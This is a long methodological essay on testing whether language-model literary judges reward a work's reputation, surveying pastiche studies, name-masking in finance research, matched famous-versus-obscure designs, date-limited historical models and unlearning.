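Moëll's pastiches were one researcher's work, and better ones now exist. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models followed the same instructions, which included 20 sample extracts from each author. For 30 living authors, the researchers also gave GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on each author's complete works. Readers then saw unlabelled pairs of imitations, one human and one AI,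 and chose the better written.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the odds of choosing it are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human passage are the reverse. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))².

For the writers, who also served as the expert readers, the ratio for quality rose from 0.13 to 1.87 after fine-tuning. Converted back into percentages, the results are:

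| AI imitation | Expert readers choosing it | General readers choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | about 27% | about 57% |
| After fine-tuning on the author | 58% | 70% |

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports a somewhat larger shift in the experts' preferences. They preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% afterwards.

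So a tester can now commission AI imitations that trained writers prefer to one another's, at a median cost of $81 per author. This doesn't show that the imitations are as good as the originals, because readers judging quality saw only the two imitations. They saw the author's own passage only when judging which imitation was closer in style. An AI passage may therefore be better than a graduate student's imitation of Marilynne Robinson but much worse than her own writing.

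Other comparisons have used original work, with weaker controls. According to Smithsonian Magazine, many participants in one study preferred ChatGPT-3.5's imitations of famous poets to the poets' own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages in a blind quiz run by *The New York Times* in 2026. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post, quotes the quiz's explanation that the AI picked a strong piece of writing and made a version in "its own voice", so these passages weren't pastiches. The blogger adds that the human samples weren't all especially good and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably have recognised one of them.

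Even a pastiche as good as the original could benefit from the author's reputation, because the closer an imitation is to the author's style, the more likely a judge is to attribute it to that author. Once the AI was fine-tuned, the expert readers chose its passage as closer to the author's style 74% of the time. So if a pastiche scores as well as the original, reputation may have had no effect, or it may have raised both scores.

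The subject of a pastiche also has to be chosen carefully. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their writers and models a detailed description of what happens in a real passage by the author. This makes the imitation easy to compare with the original, but a judge that knows the book may recognise the scene. Their AI passages shared few word sequences with the originals, which rules out copying, but the plot could still be familiar. To test recognition, I would give blind readers each pastiche and its original, keep only the pairs they rate about equally, and then ask the judge to name the author of each pastiche.

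### What happened when researchers hid company names

Finance researchers have several years' more experience with this method. To test whether a language model can predict share prices, they give it old news and check its predictions against what happened next. If the model was trained after the event, its training data may include the outcome, so many researchers mask the company's name in the text.

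Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". Because a product name such as "iPhone" would still identify the company, they also removed the names of up to 20 of each company's products. Some clues remained. One headline no longer contained "Microsoft" or "Xbox" but still mentioned the game *Halo Infinite*.

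Within GPT-3.5's training period, trading on headlines with the company names masked was more profitable than trading on the original headlines, especially for large companies. Glasserman and Lin had expected masking to make the predictions worse, because the model could no longer use its memory. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company was distracting it from the headline. A literary judge's knowledge could likewise mislead it in either direction, so a tester shouldn't assume that hiding a famous book's identity will lower its score.

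Later models could still recognise altered texts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o part of a conference call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, with all names, numbers, places and dates masked. The remaining text was mostly generic talk about production delays and order backlogs, but GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

*The Memorization Problem* shows that masking failed most often for the best-known companies. GPT-4o identified every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, compared with 66% of those by other large companies, 41% by medium-sized ones and 31% by small ones. If literature works the same way, the most famous passages will be the hardest to disguise, and a tester who alters every passage by the same method may prevent recognition only of those that were seldom recognised anyway.

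Companies were harder to identify from shorter texts. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time for the largest firms, barely better than the 7.0% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. Random guessing would have scored 1.4%. But such short or vague texts contain little to judge. In the paper's example, "a company reported weak demand" hides the company but is useless for a forecast, while adding that it makes smartphones and sells them in China points to Apple.

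*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, uses a recognition check that would suit literature well. The researchers gave models masked news and a choice of four companies of similar size from the same sector. Commercial models picked the right company 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. The baseline was higher than the 25% expected from random guessing because it allowed for what a model could guess from how much news each company usually gets. For an altered novel, a tester could offer four authors of the same period and similar fame, since a model that can't name the author unprompted may still pick the right one from a list.

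However, recognition doesn't necessarily change the verdict. When Dehkordi and colleagues restored the real names, the model they tested this on didn't make better predictions, though they don't treat this as proof that memory played no part. Someone testing a literary judge therefore has to measure both whether the model recognises the altered passage and whether its score changes.

Masking a text can remove useful information as well as clues to its identity. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini company conference calls held after its cutoff date and asked how likely each company was to have its credit rating downgraded. Masking made the predictions worse even though the model could not have memorised the outcomes, so it must have removed something useful from the text. For example, 10,000 redundancies may signal collapse at a struggling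 shop chain and good discipline at a profitable technology company, but the two announcements look the same once the name and number are masked.

Wu and colleagues traced about 41% of the damage to evidence that disappeared or that the model no longer picked out. The other 59% came from cases where the model cited the same passage as before but judged the risk differently. So a small change to the names can alter how a model reads sentences the tester left unchanged.

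The difference between the original score and the masked score therefore doesn't measure only memory, because masking would lower the score even if the model remembered nothing. The calls held after the cutoff date show how large that effect is. In a literary test, obscure passages can show the same thing.

### Comparing the losses

The better design is to alter famous and obscure passages in the same way and see which lose more. The tester starts with two groups that blind human readers rate equally, one famous and one that the judge can't know by reputation. The same person or model alters all of them under the same instructions, and the judge scores every version in a separate session. With invented numbers:

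| Passages | Original | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 9.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Obscure | 8.1 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Difference | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The obscure passages had no reputation to lose, so their 0.8 points are the cost of the alteration. If the famous passages paid the same cost, their other 0.8 points came from losing recognition:

excess loss = (9.2 − 7.6) − (8.1 − 7.3) = 0.8.

Economists call this a difference in differences. The method doesn't require the judge to rate the two groups equally to begin with. In the example, the famous passages still score 0.3 higher after the alteration, perhaps because they have other qualities the judge rates highly or because it still recognises some of them.

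A little algebra shows what the method assumes. Let *h* be the harm that the alteration does to a group's score through the text alone, and let *r* be the average number of points that recognition adds to the famous group. Then

excess loss = (*h*_famous − *h*_obscure) + (*r*_before − *r*_after).

The excess loss equals the contribution of recognition only if the alterations harm both groups equally, *r*_after is zero, and the scale leaves room for the scores to change.

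The assumption most likely to fail is that alteration harms famous and obscure passages equally. When Moëll rewrote passages in a generic voice, Woolf's lost 5.7 points and Orwell's lost 0.4. A famous group of writers like Woolf would therefore lose more than an obscure group of plain stylists, even if the judge recognised nobody. The tester should match the groups for style as well as quality, and have blind readers rate the altered versions too. Suppose these readers score the famous passages 1.0 point lower after alteration and the obscure ones 0.6 lower. Then 0.4 of the judge's 0.8-point excess loss probably reflects real damage, and the other 0.4 recognition. This correction is approximate, since people and models may use the scale differently. Each reader should see only one version of a passage, because anyone who has read the original will judge the altered version against it.

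The top of the scale can hide some of the effect. If the judge would have given the famous originals 10.5 but has to stop at 10, their measured loss is half a point too small. Severe alteration can cause the opposite error. If every altered passage scores 3, the famous passages in the example lose 6.2 points and the obscure ones 5.1. The excess loss of 1.1 is then the same as the original gap between them, and the tester can't tell what caused that gap. This is a real danger, because Moëll's most heavily damaged passages all scored between 2 and 5. The best alteration is therefore the mildest one that stops the judge from recognising the text.

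The tester must check whether the judge still recognises the altered passages. Suppose it recognised 90% of the famous originals and still recognises 30% of the altered versions. Recognition has then fallen by 60 percentage points, so if the excess loss is 0.8 points, the effect for a passage that goes from recognised to unrecognised would be about 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.3 points. This assumes that recognition changes the score by the same amount for every passage.

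Partial recognition can also bias the result the other way. If the judge marks down "124 was mean" as a clumsy copy of *Beloved*, the excess loss will be too large, because obscure passages can't be penalised in this way. Passages without famous lines are therefore safer to use.

The number of passages matters more than the number of runs. If losses vary between passages with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 40 famous and 40 obscure passages give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.3 around an excess loss of 0.8. With five in each group, the interval is about −1 to 2.6, which is nearly useless. Mild alterations also reduce the number of passages needed. In Moëll's results, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.46 when the vocabulary was simplified and 2.06 when the voice was made generic. The required number of passages grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a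 test that rewrites the voice would need about 20 times as many passages as one that simplifies the vocabulary to reach the same precision.

For passages that can be identified from a few details, I would add a version of the test that needs no obscure passage for comparison. The tester makes two altered copies of the famous page. One replaces the details that identify the book, such as the house number and the main character's name. The other replaces the same number of details that don't identify it. If blind readers like both copies equally and only the first stops the judge from recognising the book, a lower score for the first copy is good evidence that recognition was raising the score.

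## Choosing texts whose reputation the model cannot know

Altering a famous passage always risks making it worse. A tester can avoid that risk by using unaltered texts with no reputation the model could have learned, such as unpublished work, books newer than the model, sealed contest entries or novels by forgotten contemporaries of famous authors. None of these is completely safe, because information about the author or the text's standing can still reach the model.

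### Unpublished work

In *Can AI spot AI-written stories?*, Kucharski tested whether Claude would recognise human fiction as human. Claude might have trained on published stories, so Kucharski used ten from a personal collection, much of it unpublished. A couple of stories in the collection had appeared in print, one of them in *Nature*, so anyone copying this method should check each text's publication history.

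An unpublished page can still reveal a well-known author's style, as Kelsey Piper's drafts did. Work by writers who have published little under their own names is safer. The tester should also ask these writers whether they have posted the work to an online writing group or pasted it into a chatbot, since some companies train on users' conversations.

The other difficulty is that unpublished fiction may be worse. Much of it is unpublished because editors turned it down, so a judge that prefers the famous texts may be right. The unpublished texts need blind human ratings before they can be used for comparison.

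### Books newer than the model

A novel published after the cutoff date has no reviews in the training data, but its author may have decades of them. The Readers Room's *battle of the bots which ai can predict the booker* (2026) collected chatbots' predictions for the 2026 Booker Prize. One list included new novels by George Saunders, Ali Smith and Julian Barnes, along with books by Sebastian Barry and Louise Kennedy that were due out in September, two months after the article appeared. Few people can have read those last two. The chatbot may have found publicity for them online or just known the authors' names, but either way it picked them as contenders before there was much to judge them by.

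First novels are therefore a better choice than new novels by established writers. Even a first novel may have had an extract in a magazine or praise from other novelists months before publication, so the relevant date is when the first extract or praise appeared. Web search has to be off, or the judge can look up the reviews.

Training cutoff dates are uncertain, and sources can disagree about them. Cooper and colleagues give Llama 3.1's cutoff as July 2024, while *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) lists it among models trained only on data from before 2024. A novel published in spring 2024 could therefore be in the training data according to the first source, but not according to the second. I would choose texts published at least six months after the latest cutoff date that any source gives.

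The training cutoff that matters is the judge's. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), all the research papers were newer than the training of the model that generated competing ideas, but the judge was a newer model and might have seen some of them. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared five judges on 74 research ideas from papers submitted to a conference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had by far the latest cutoff, agreed most closely with the human reviewers. It may have been the best judge, or it may have learned in training how the papers had fared.

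To check whether a judge has memorised a text, a tester can use the method in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which audited 11 LLM judges of student essays. The researchers gave each judge the first 150 words of an essay, asked it to continue, and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the original. They did the same with artificial essays generated after every judge's training had ended. A judge failed if its overlap on the real essays was more than three standard deviations above its overlap on the artificial ones. None failed, even though one of the two collections of real essays had been public since 2012. But passing only shows that the judge can't recite the text.

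### Six hundred new novels

Yang and Jin built the largest test of this kind. They collected 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, along with their average ratings on the book site Goodreads, and tested the judges on 150 of them. The novels averaged 121,000 tokens, so the judges either scored them chapter by chapter or worked from a summary with excerpts.

To measure agreement they used Kendall's correlation, which compares every possible pair of books. It is the share of pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, the first column below therefore converts directly into the second:

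| Judge | Kendall correlation with Goodreads | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 53% |
| GPT-4o, from a summary | 0.134 | 57% |
| GPT-4o, chapter by chapter | 0.152 | 58% |
| NovelCritique, from a summary | 0.277 | 64% |

Random guessing would give 50%. NovelCritique is a small model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 Goodreads reviews of the other 450 novels. Its advantage may come from having learned what Goodreads users like rather than from reading better.

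I don't think these low figures show that LLM judges do badly once they can't rely on a book's reputation. Yang and Jin had no comparable set of famous books, and Goodreads ratings are a poor measure of quality. The raters know who wrote the book and have usually chosen it because they expect to like it, so a romance's ratings come mainly from people who enjoy romances.

The test isn't fully blind either. The judges saw each book's title, genre and premise, which could be enough to identify a new novel in a well-known series. Yang and Jin provide an anonymised version of the test set for later models, which may have been trained on text about these books.

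### Sealed entries and a review contest

A contest can supply texts that nobody outside it has seen. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of the Thai bar exam, had three examiners write new questions and reference answers before collecting any responses, so no model could have seen them online. A model could still have learned from public legal texts what a good answer usually looks like. In a literary contest, it could similarly have learned what past winners were like. The best entries also stop being unseen once the organisers publish them.

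The yearly review contest on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, suits this purpose well. Entries are anonymous until voting ends, so readers' scores are close to blind ratings, although some entrants probably get their friends to vote. On 5 June 2026 the blogger Philosophy Bear, in *What if self-promotion didn't matter anymore?*, proposed having an AI judge that year's entries while the contest was running. The trial that followed a few days later instead used the 2025 contest, whose results were already public.

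In *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, Philosophy Bear describes using two AI models to score 57 essays, all under 8,000 words. Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, read two essays at a time and scored each from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a typical competent entry. Each essay was paired with ten different rivals, appearing first in five pairs and second in five, and its result was its average score. The larger Claude Opus then judged the same pairs, and Philosophy Bear averaged the two models' results.

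Having the models score essays in pairs was a compromise between asking them to pick a winner and having them score each essay alone. When they only had to pick a winner, they favoured whichever essay came first, and their choice didn't show how close the two essays were. Scoring essays one at a time had left them without a standard for comparison.

The combined ranking correlated with the readers' ranking at 0.76. On Yang and Jin's measure that would be roughly 0.55, which means the two rankings would put about 77% of pairs in the same order. Five of the 57 essays had been finalists, and the models put four of them in their top five, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries. They ranked the other finalist, an essay on taking part in clinical trials, 19th. Philosophy Bear suspects it appealed especially to the blog's many medical readers.

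Philosophy Bear knew which essays were finalists but not how readers had ranked them, and knew only that 20 others had finished outside the top 50. The 0.76 therefore comes from a statistical method that allows for ranks known only within a range. The readers' ranking was also noisy. One reader of Astral Codex Ten calculated that a single extra rating of 1 would have moved a review of the invented language Toki Pona down four places.

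Assuming 32 readers per essay and a reliability of 0.5, Philosophy Bear estimates that the correlation would have been about 0.80 with many more readers. If 0.5 is the reliability of a single reader, the standard correction gives only about 0.77, so I would use the uncorrected figure.

### The extraction error

The first run went wrong because 14 files were faulty, though five of them were only cut short. When Philosophy Bear asked Opus to defend its low score for a review of *The Zone of Interest*, Opus found that the file contained four essays stuck together. The essays had come from a large shared document, and Philosophy Bear explains that the script used to split it relied on titles and heading levels that were easy to misread.

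When the 14 essays with faulty text were dropped, 43 remained and the correlation was much higher. Philosophy Bear then reran those 14 with the correct text, added two essays that the script had missed, and cut two others that turned out to be faulty, which left 57.

Philosophy Bear argues that any remaining errors would be random and so would lower the correlation. That is probably true, but the search for errors began with a score that looked wrong, and correcting only the surprising results raises agreement even when the judge is poor. The search did extend to the other essays, so this is less of a worry here. Checking every file before looking at any scores would be better still.

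### Could the models have known the results?

Philosophy Bear thought contamination unlikely because automated scrapers could not reach the essays, which had to be retrieved by hand. This is less convincing for the finalists, because Astral Codex Ten shows all entries on Google Docs but publishes the finalists on the blog itself. Voting on the 2025 finalists (*Vote In The 2025 Non-Book Review Contest*) closed on 13 October 2025, and *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* (2025) then gave the titles of all but one, which had been removed at its author's request. The essays behind the four-out-of-five result were therefore the ones a model was most likely to have seen.

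Philosophy Bear also doubts that a model would remember an essay accurately after seeing it only a few times. But the model would only need to remember that a review on this subject had been a finalist. Opus never mentioned the contest results in its reasoning, which is not very reassuring because judges often leave out what influenced them. That reasoning also came from a separate version of the experiment, and the judges that produced the 0.76 gave scores without reasons.

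Contamination probably doesn't explain most of the correlation, because 52 of the 57 essays weren't finalists and had much less exposure. One easy check that would help is to ask each model, in a new session with search turned off, which reviews reached the 2025 final. Another is to recalculate the correlation without the finalists, though it will fall somewhat in any case because the remaining essays are closer in quality.

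Philosophy Bear promised to run a stronger test on the 2026 contest, before anyone knew the results. *Choose Book Review Finalists 2026* (2026) had readers rate 162 reviews from 1 to 10, shown in random order by default, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) was still releasing anonymous finalists in August. No rerun seems to have been published. One could still be done after the results are out, if the model's training cutoff predates them and it has no web access.

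### Predicting votes and judging quality

In another version, Philosophy Bear told Opus to predict how the blog's readers would vote on the texts, "NOT to judge their quality in the abstract". Opus's scores correlated with the readers' ranking at 0.82.

The gap between 0.82 and 0.76 can't be attributed to the instruction alone, because 0.76 is for Haiku and Opus combined, while 0.82 is for Opus alone, which also wrote about 120 words on each essay before scoring it. The improvement over Opus's own quality judgements had a *p*-value of about 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The prediction prompt also named the contest, which could have helped Opus recall anything it had learned about the results in training.

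The predictor also seems to have relied on a stereotype of its readers, a risk raised in the original proposal. Its scores correlated at about 0.35 with how stereotypically masculine an essay was, but the readers' own ranking showed no such pattern. Opus showed no detectable preference of this kind when it judged quality. Philosophy Bear suspects that the predictor was better at guessing votes but worse at giving essays the scores they deserved.

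So a judge can agree closely with readers without assessing merit at all. If it moves the clinical trials essay up because many of the voters are doctors, its correlation with the vote will improve, but the change will have nothing to do with whether the essay is good. A judge asked to assess quality may do something similar without being told to, because it learned what "good" means partly from popular opinion.

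In *What is good writing?*, another blogger, jonasmoman, tried the same quality prompt on versions of Gemini and Claude. The models tended to reward evocative prose and mark down plain analytical writing, even where plainness suited a difficult argument. They also overrated arguments set out in formal notation. The trial was informal and reported no scores. In jonasmoman's view, people favour evocative prose too. If so, some of the agreement between model and readers comes from a shared bias.

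Blind readers remain useful for detecting reputation, which doesn't require them to have good taste.

### Where fame and quality come apart

A tester who uses only unseen texts can't learn how a judge treats famous ones. Measuring that requires both famous and obscure texts, chosen so that the famous ones aren't always better. If fame and blind ratings correlate at 0.8 in the sample, measuring the effect of fame takes nearly three times as many passages as it would if the two were uncorrelated (1 / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8).

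| Kind of text | Why fame and quality may differ | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minor work by a famous author | The name is better than the book | The book may have a bad reputation of its own |
| Rejected draft by a famous author | The author thought it wasn't good enough | It may share sentences with the famous version |
| Novel by a once-celebrated author | Readers stopped caring, perhaps unfairly | Old praise or mockery may be in the training data |
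| Obscure passage that blind readers like | Nobody has written about it | The high rating may be partly luck |

Orwell did not want *A Clergyman's Daughter* reprinted. If a judge recognises his style and scores a dull page of the book above a page from an obscure text that blind readers prefer, it may be responding to his name. Drafts are riskier to use as test texts. *Trimalchio*, an early version of *The Great Gatsby*, contains so much of the finished novel that a model may treat the two as the same book.

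Forgotten contemporaries are good comparisons for famous authors because they wrote in the same period and often in the same genres. But a model may have memorised some of their novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online. A forgotten author can also have a bad reputation. Critics mocked Marie Corelli even while she was outselling everyone else. A tester should therefore measure a forgotten author's reputation instead of assuming that there isn't one.

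The title-only score does this, and it is also useful to count how often a model names a book. Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, asked four models for lists of books in many ways and collected 30,302 answers. *Pride and Prejudice* appeared 652 times and *1984* 418 times, while the median title appeared twice. The count measures fame rather than memorisation, but it can't separate an unknown book from a slightly known one, since neither is likely to come up.

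### An unmatched comparison

Wang and Zhou (2026) did not match the texts they compared in *SAGE*, which makes their results hard to interpret. They had GPT-5-mini score 50 canonical short stories and 30 pulp magazine stories from 1 to 5 on cultural, emotional and philosophical depth. The canonical stories averaged 4.02 and the pulp stories 3.85, and the difference was not significant on any of the three scales.

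This doesn't show that reputation had little effect, because the two groups of stories had little in common except their length, which was between 2,000 and 8,000 words. The canonical stories came from 1835 to 1990 and from several languages, and the pulp stories from 1880 to 1950. There were no blind human ratings, so we don't know what the gap should have been. If blind readers had preferred the pulp stories, even a gap of 0.17 would be suspicious. The test was also not very precise. From the published averages and spreads, I get a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.5 points for the gap in philosophical depth.

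Wang and Zhou also collected title-only scores, which differed from the text-only scores by at most 0.09 points on average in any group. They argue that this rules out an effect of reputation, because the scores were just as close for 20 stories written by language models, whose titles should be unfamiliar to the judge.

I draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The AI stories averaged 2.83, more than a point below the human ones. If their titles really carried no information, the model could not have inferred from them that the stories deserved such low scores. Perhaps the author's name revealed that a machine had written them, or perhaps the model gives low marks to any unfamiliar story. The canonical stories' scores hardly change when the model gets the text, but we would expect that whether the model relies on reputation or its reading agrees with the critics. Equal averages can also hide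 large differences between individual stories.

### Matching famous and obscure passages

Here is how I would build a matched set:

1. Choose the famous passages and collect at least five times as many obscure ones from the same decades and genres. Leave out well-known lines.
2. Cut all of them to about the same length, at similar points in the book, such as the start of a middle chapter.
3. Get title-only scores from the judge, and drop any "obscure" work that scores clearly above invented titles.
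4. Have people rate every passage blind, excluding anyone who recognises it.
5. Pair each famous passage with an obscure one of the same genre, within ten years of its date, within 10% of its length and within 0.3 points of its blind rating.
6. Have a new group of readers rate the chosen pairs, and use only these new ratings to check that the two groups are equal.

The last step may look unnecessary, but without it the match will usually be unfair to the famous passages. An obscure passage with an unusually high rating is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in its readers. Suppose the obscure passages average 5 out of 7 and the famous ones 6, and 70% of the variation in ratings within each group reflects real differences between passages. If the tester picks one from each group that scored 6.5, the best estimates of their true ratings are

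obscure: 5 + 0.7 × (6.5 − 5) = 6.05

famous: 6 + 0.7 × (6.5 − 6) = 6.35.

The famous passage is actually 0.3 points better, even though the two passages received identical ratings. A judge that correctly scored it higher would therefore look biased. New readers won't repeat the chance errors in the first group's ratings, so their ratings should show the difference, and the tester can then choose a better match.

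Some famous passages will have no obscure match. If blind readers give a page of Woolf 6.8 and no obscure page scores above 6.2, the tester should leave the Woolf page out and report the omission. The result then applies only to famous pages with an obscure match, which may exclude the very best.

Even when the passages are well matched, the judge may prefer the famous ones for reasons of taste, such as a preference for long sentences. Including some passages by famous authors that the judge doesn't recognise helps to test for this. If the judge prefers those passages just as strongly, recognition is probably not the reason.

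A test that uses only unseen texts is simpler, and it is the right one for a magazine that wants help with unsolicited manuscripts, but it cannot validate the judge's scores for classics. Two judges could both agree with blind readers at 0.76 on unpublished essays, and give those essays identical scores, even if one of them adds two points whenever it recognises a famous author. Their scores would differ only on texts whose author that judge recognised, such as a page of *Beloved*.

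## Changing what the model knows while the text stays the same

A researcher who can choose or retrain the model can give the same page to two judges, only one of which recognises it. That judge's score estimates *S*(text, recognised), and the other's estimates *S*(text, not recognised). Of all the tests, this one comes closest to observing the recognition effect, because differences in the text can't explain a difference in score. However, it is hard to find two judges that differ only in whether they recognise the page.

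*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a current model to act as if its cutoff were earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. Changing what the model knows therefore requires changing the model itself.

### Judges from before the fame

*The Great Gatsby* had mixed reviews in 1925 and became a classic only after the Second World War. A model whose training data stopped in 1930 could have learned from the novel and its first reviews, but not from the later praise.

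Several models of this kind now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, built from a corpus of 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models limited to text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Nobody seems to have published a test that uses any of these models as a literary judge.

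Luo and colleagues checked five models for leaks by asking about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff means that later text got into the training data. These are the results under their more lenient marking, which did not require the right year:

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events it knew | Later events it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
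| talkie (chat version) | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (chat version) | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low rates in the last column do not prove that little information has leaked in from later periods, because a model that can recall only a fifth of the events from its own period will also fail to recall most of what has leaked in.

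Some of TypewriterLM's leaks came from library catalogues, which date a journal by the year it began. A journal founded before 1913 could therefore bring in volumes from decades later, and Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this error. Talkie's leaks include information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also warn about modern introductions and footnotes in old books, which would do the most harm in a literary test. A reprint of *Gatsby* catalogued under 1925 might open with an essay calling it a masterpiece, and a quiz on historical events would not detect that leak. A tester should ask the model to score the book from its title alone and to describe what critics have said about it.

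### Ability and period taste

Date-limited models are also weaker than modern ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, talkie scored 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of talkie's size, scored 48.8%, and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%. A judge this weak might give *Gatsby* an ordinary mark because it can't tell good prose from bad.

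Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans probably explain part of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. The twin is the best comparison available for talkie, but web pages differ from old books in much more than date. Yakura and colleagues conclude that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cutoff, so a researcher can attribute an effect only to the combined differences between the models.

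Training a model on different text can also change its taste. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in an older style, GPT-2 XL's score fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Each model did better on prose like its training text, and a judge might well prefer such prose too.

The cutoff doesn't fix which period's taste the model reflects. The historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860 (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Res Obscura). A low score for *Gatsby* could therefore reflect Victorian taste as much as the absence of later fame. Farr (2026) writes in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that talkie's developers used the data that was easiest to find instead of building a representative collection, so the model may not reflect the typical taste of any period.

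Talkie's chat version also has modern influences, because Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to rate its answers during training and another to hold practice conversations with it. The base version, which only continues text, avoids this problem but doesn't reliably answer a request for a score.

A tester could get a verdict from the base version by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about English-language writing and knowledge from 1831 to 1930. When the models wrote their own answers, talkie's chat version scored 32.9 on the writing tasks, against 71.7 for GPT-5.6. But when the test measured which of several given answers each model gave the highest probability, talkie's base version beat every other open model tested. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the base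 version chose correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin.

For a literary test, one could put the start of a review after the passage and compare two endings, one favourable and one not:

verdict = log P(praise | passage) − log P(dismissal | passage).

The tester would average this over many pairs of phrases from the period, such as "a work of rare power" and "a tedious performance", and subtract the value the model gives with no passage. Nobody has yet shown that the result tracks literary quality, so the tester would first need to check it against the ratings of people reading blind.

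Comparing two models from the same family with different training cutoffs removes more of the unwanted differences. Ranke-4B's 1913 and 1946 models are the same size and should share much of their training text. *Moby-Dick* appeared in 1851 and was largely neglected until critics revived it in the 1920s. Suppose the later model's scores are 1.0 point higher than the earlier model's for pages of *Moby-Dick*, and 0.3 points higher for pages from books whose reputations hardly changed. The extra 0.7 points would be evidence that the revival raised the score. But the revival also brought new editions, so the later model's training text may include more copies of the novel, and familiarity could explain some of the rise.

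### Counting the criticism

If a model's training corpus is searchable, a researcher can count how often a work and criticism of it appear there. Mozafari and colleagues showed that the OLMo models' judgements of popularity follow such counts, but nobody seems to have compared the counts with the scores models give literary works in blind judging.

The useful step would be to count copies of the text separately from discussions of it:

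blind score = *a* + *b* × (people's blind rating) + *c* × log(copies of the text) + *d* × log(discussions of the work).

A positive *c* would suggest that familiar wording raises the score, and a positive *d* would suggest that reputation does. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 discussions to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The researcher should also classify a sample of the discussions as praise or criticism, since a widely mocked bestseller may have thousands of hostile ones. Title matches need checking too, because most appearances of the word "beloved" don't refer to Morrison's novel.

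Wikipedia page views are a poor substitute for these counts. Among the 200 most frequent works of art in Mozafari and colleagues' sample, page views had a correlation of only 0.16 with appearances in the corpus.

Like the regression on title-only scores, this regression will overstate the effect of reputation if blind readers miss some of what makes *Beloved* good. It is most useful for finding works that the critics discuss far more, or far less, than blind readers' ratings would predict. The tester can then examine those works by other methods.

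### Removing what the model knows

In principle, a researcher could remove a model's knowledge of *Beloved* and have it score the page again. The usual technique, called unlearning, trains a finished model further so that it stops producing information about a subject. Its use in literary judgement is still only a proposal.

Training a model to forget a book may not remove everything it knows about it. In the best-known attempt on a literary subject, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a Llama 2 model in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the altered model seemed unfamiliar with the books under the original test but still answered questions about them roughly as well as before. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects. A model trained to forget Morrison could likewise stop naming her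 while her reputation still raised the score.

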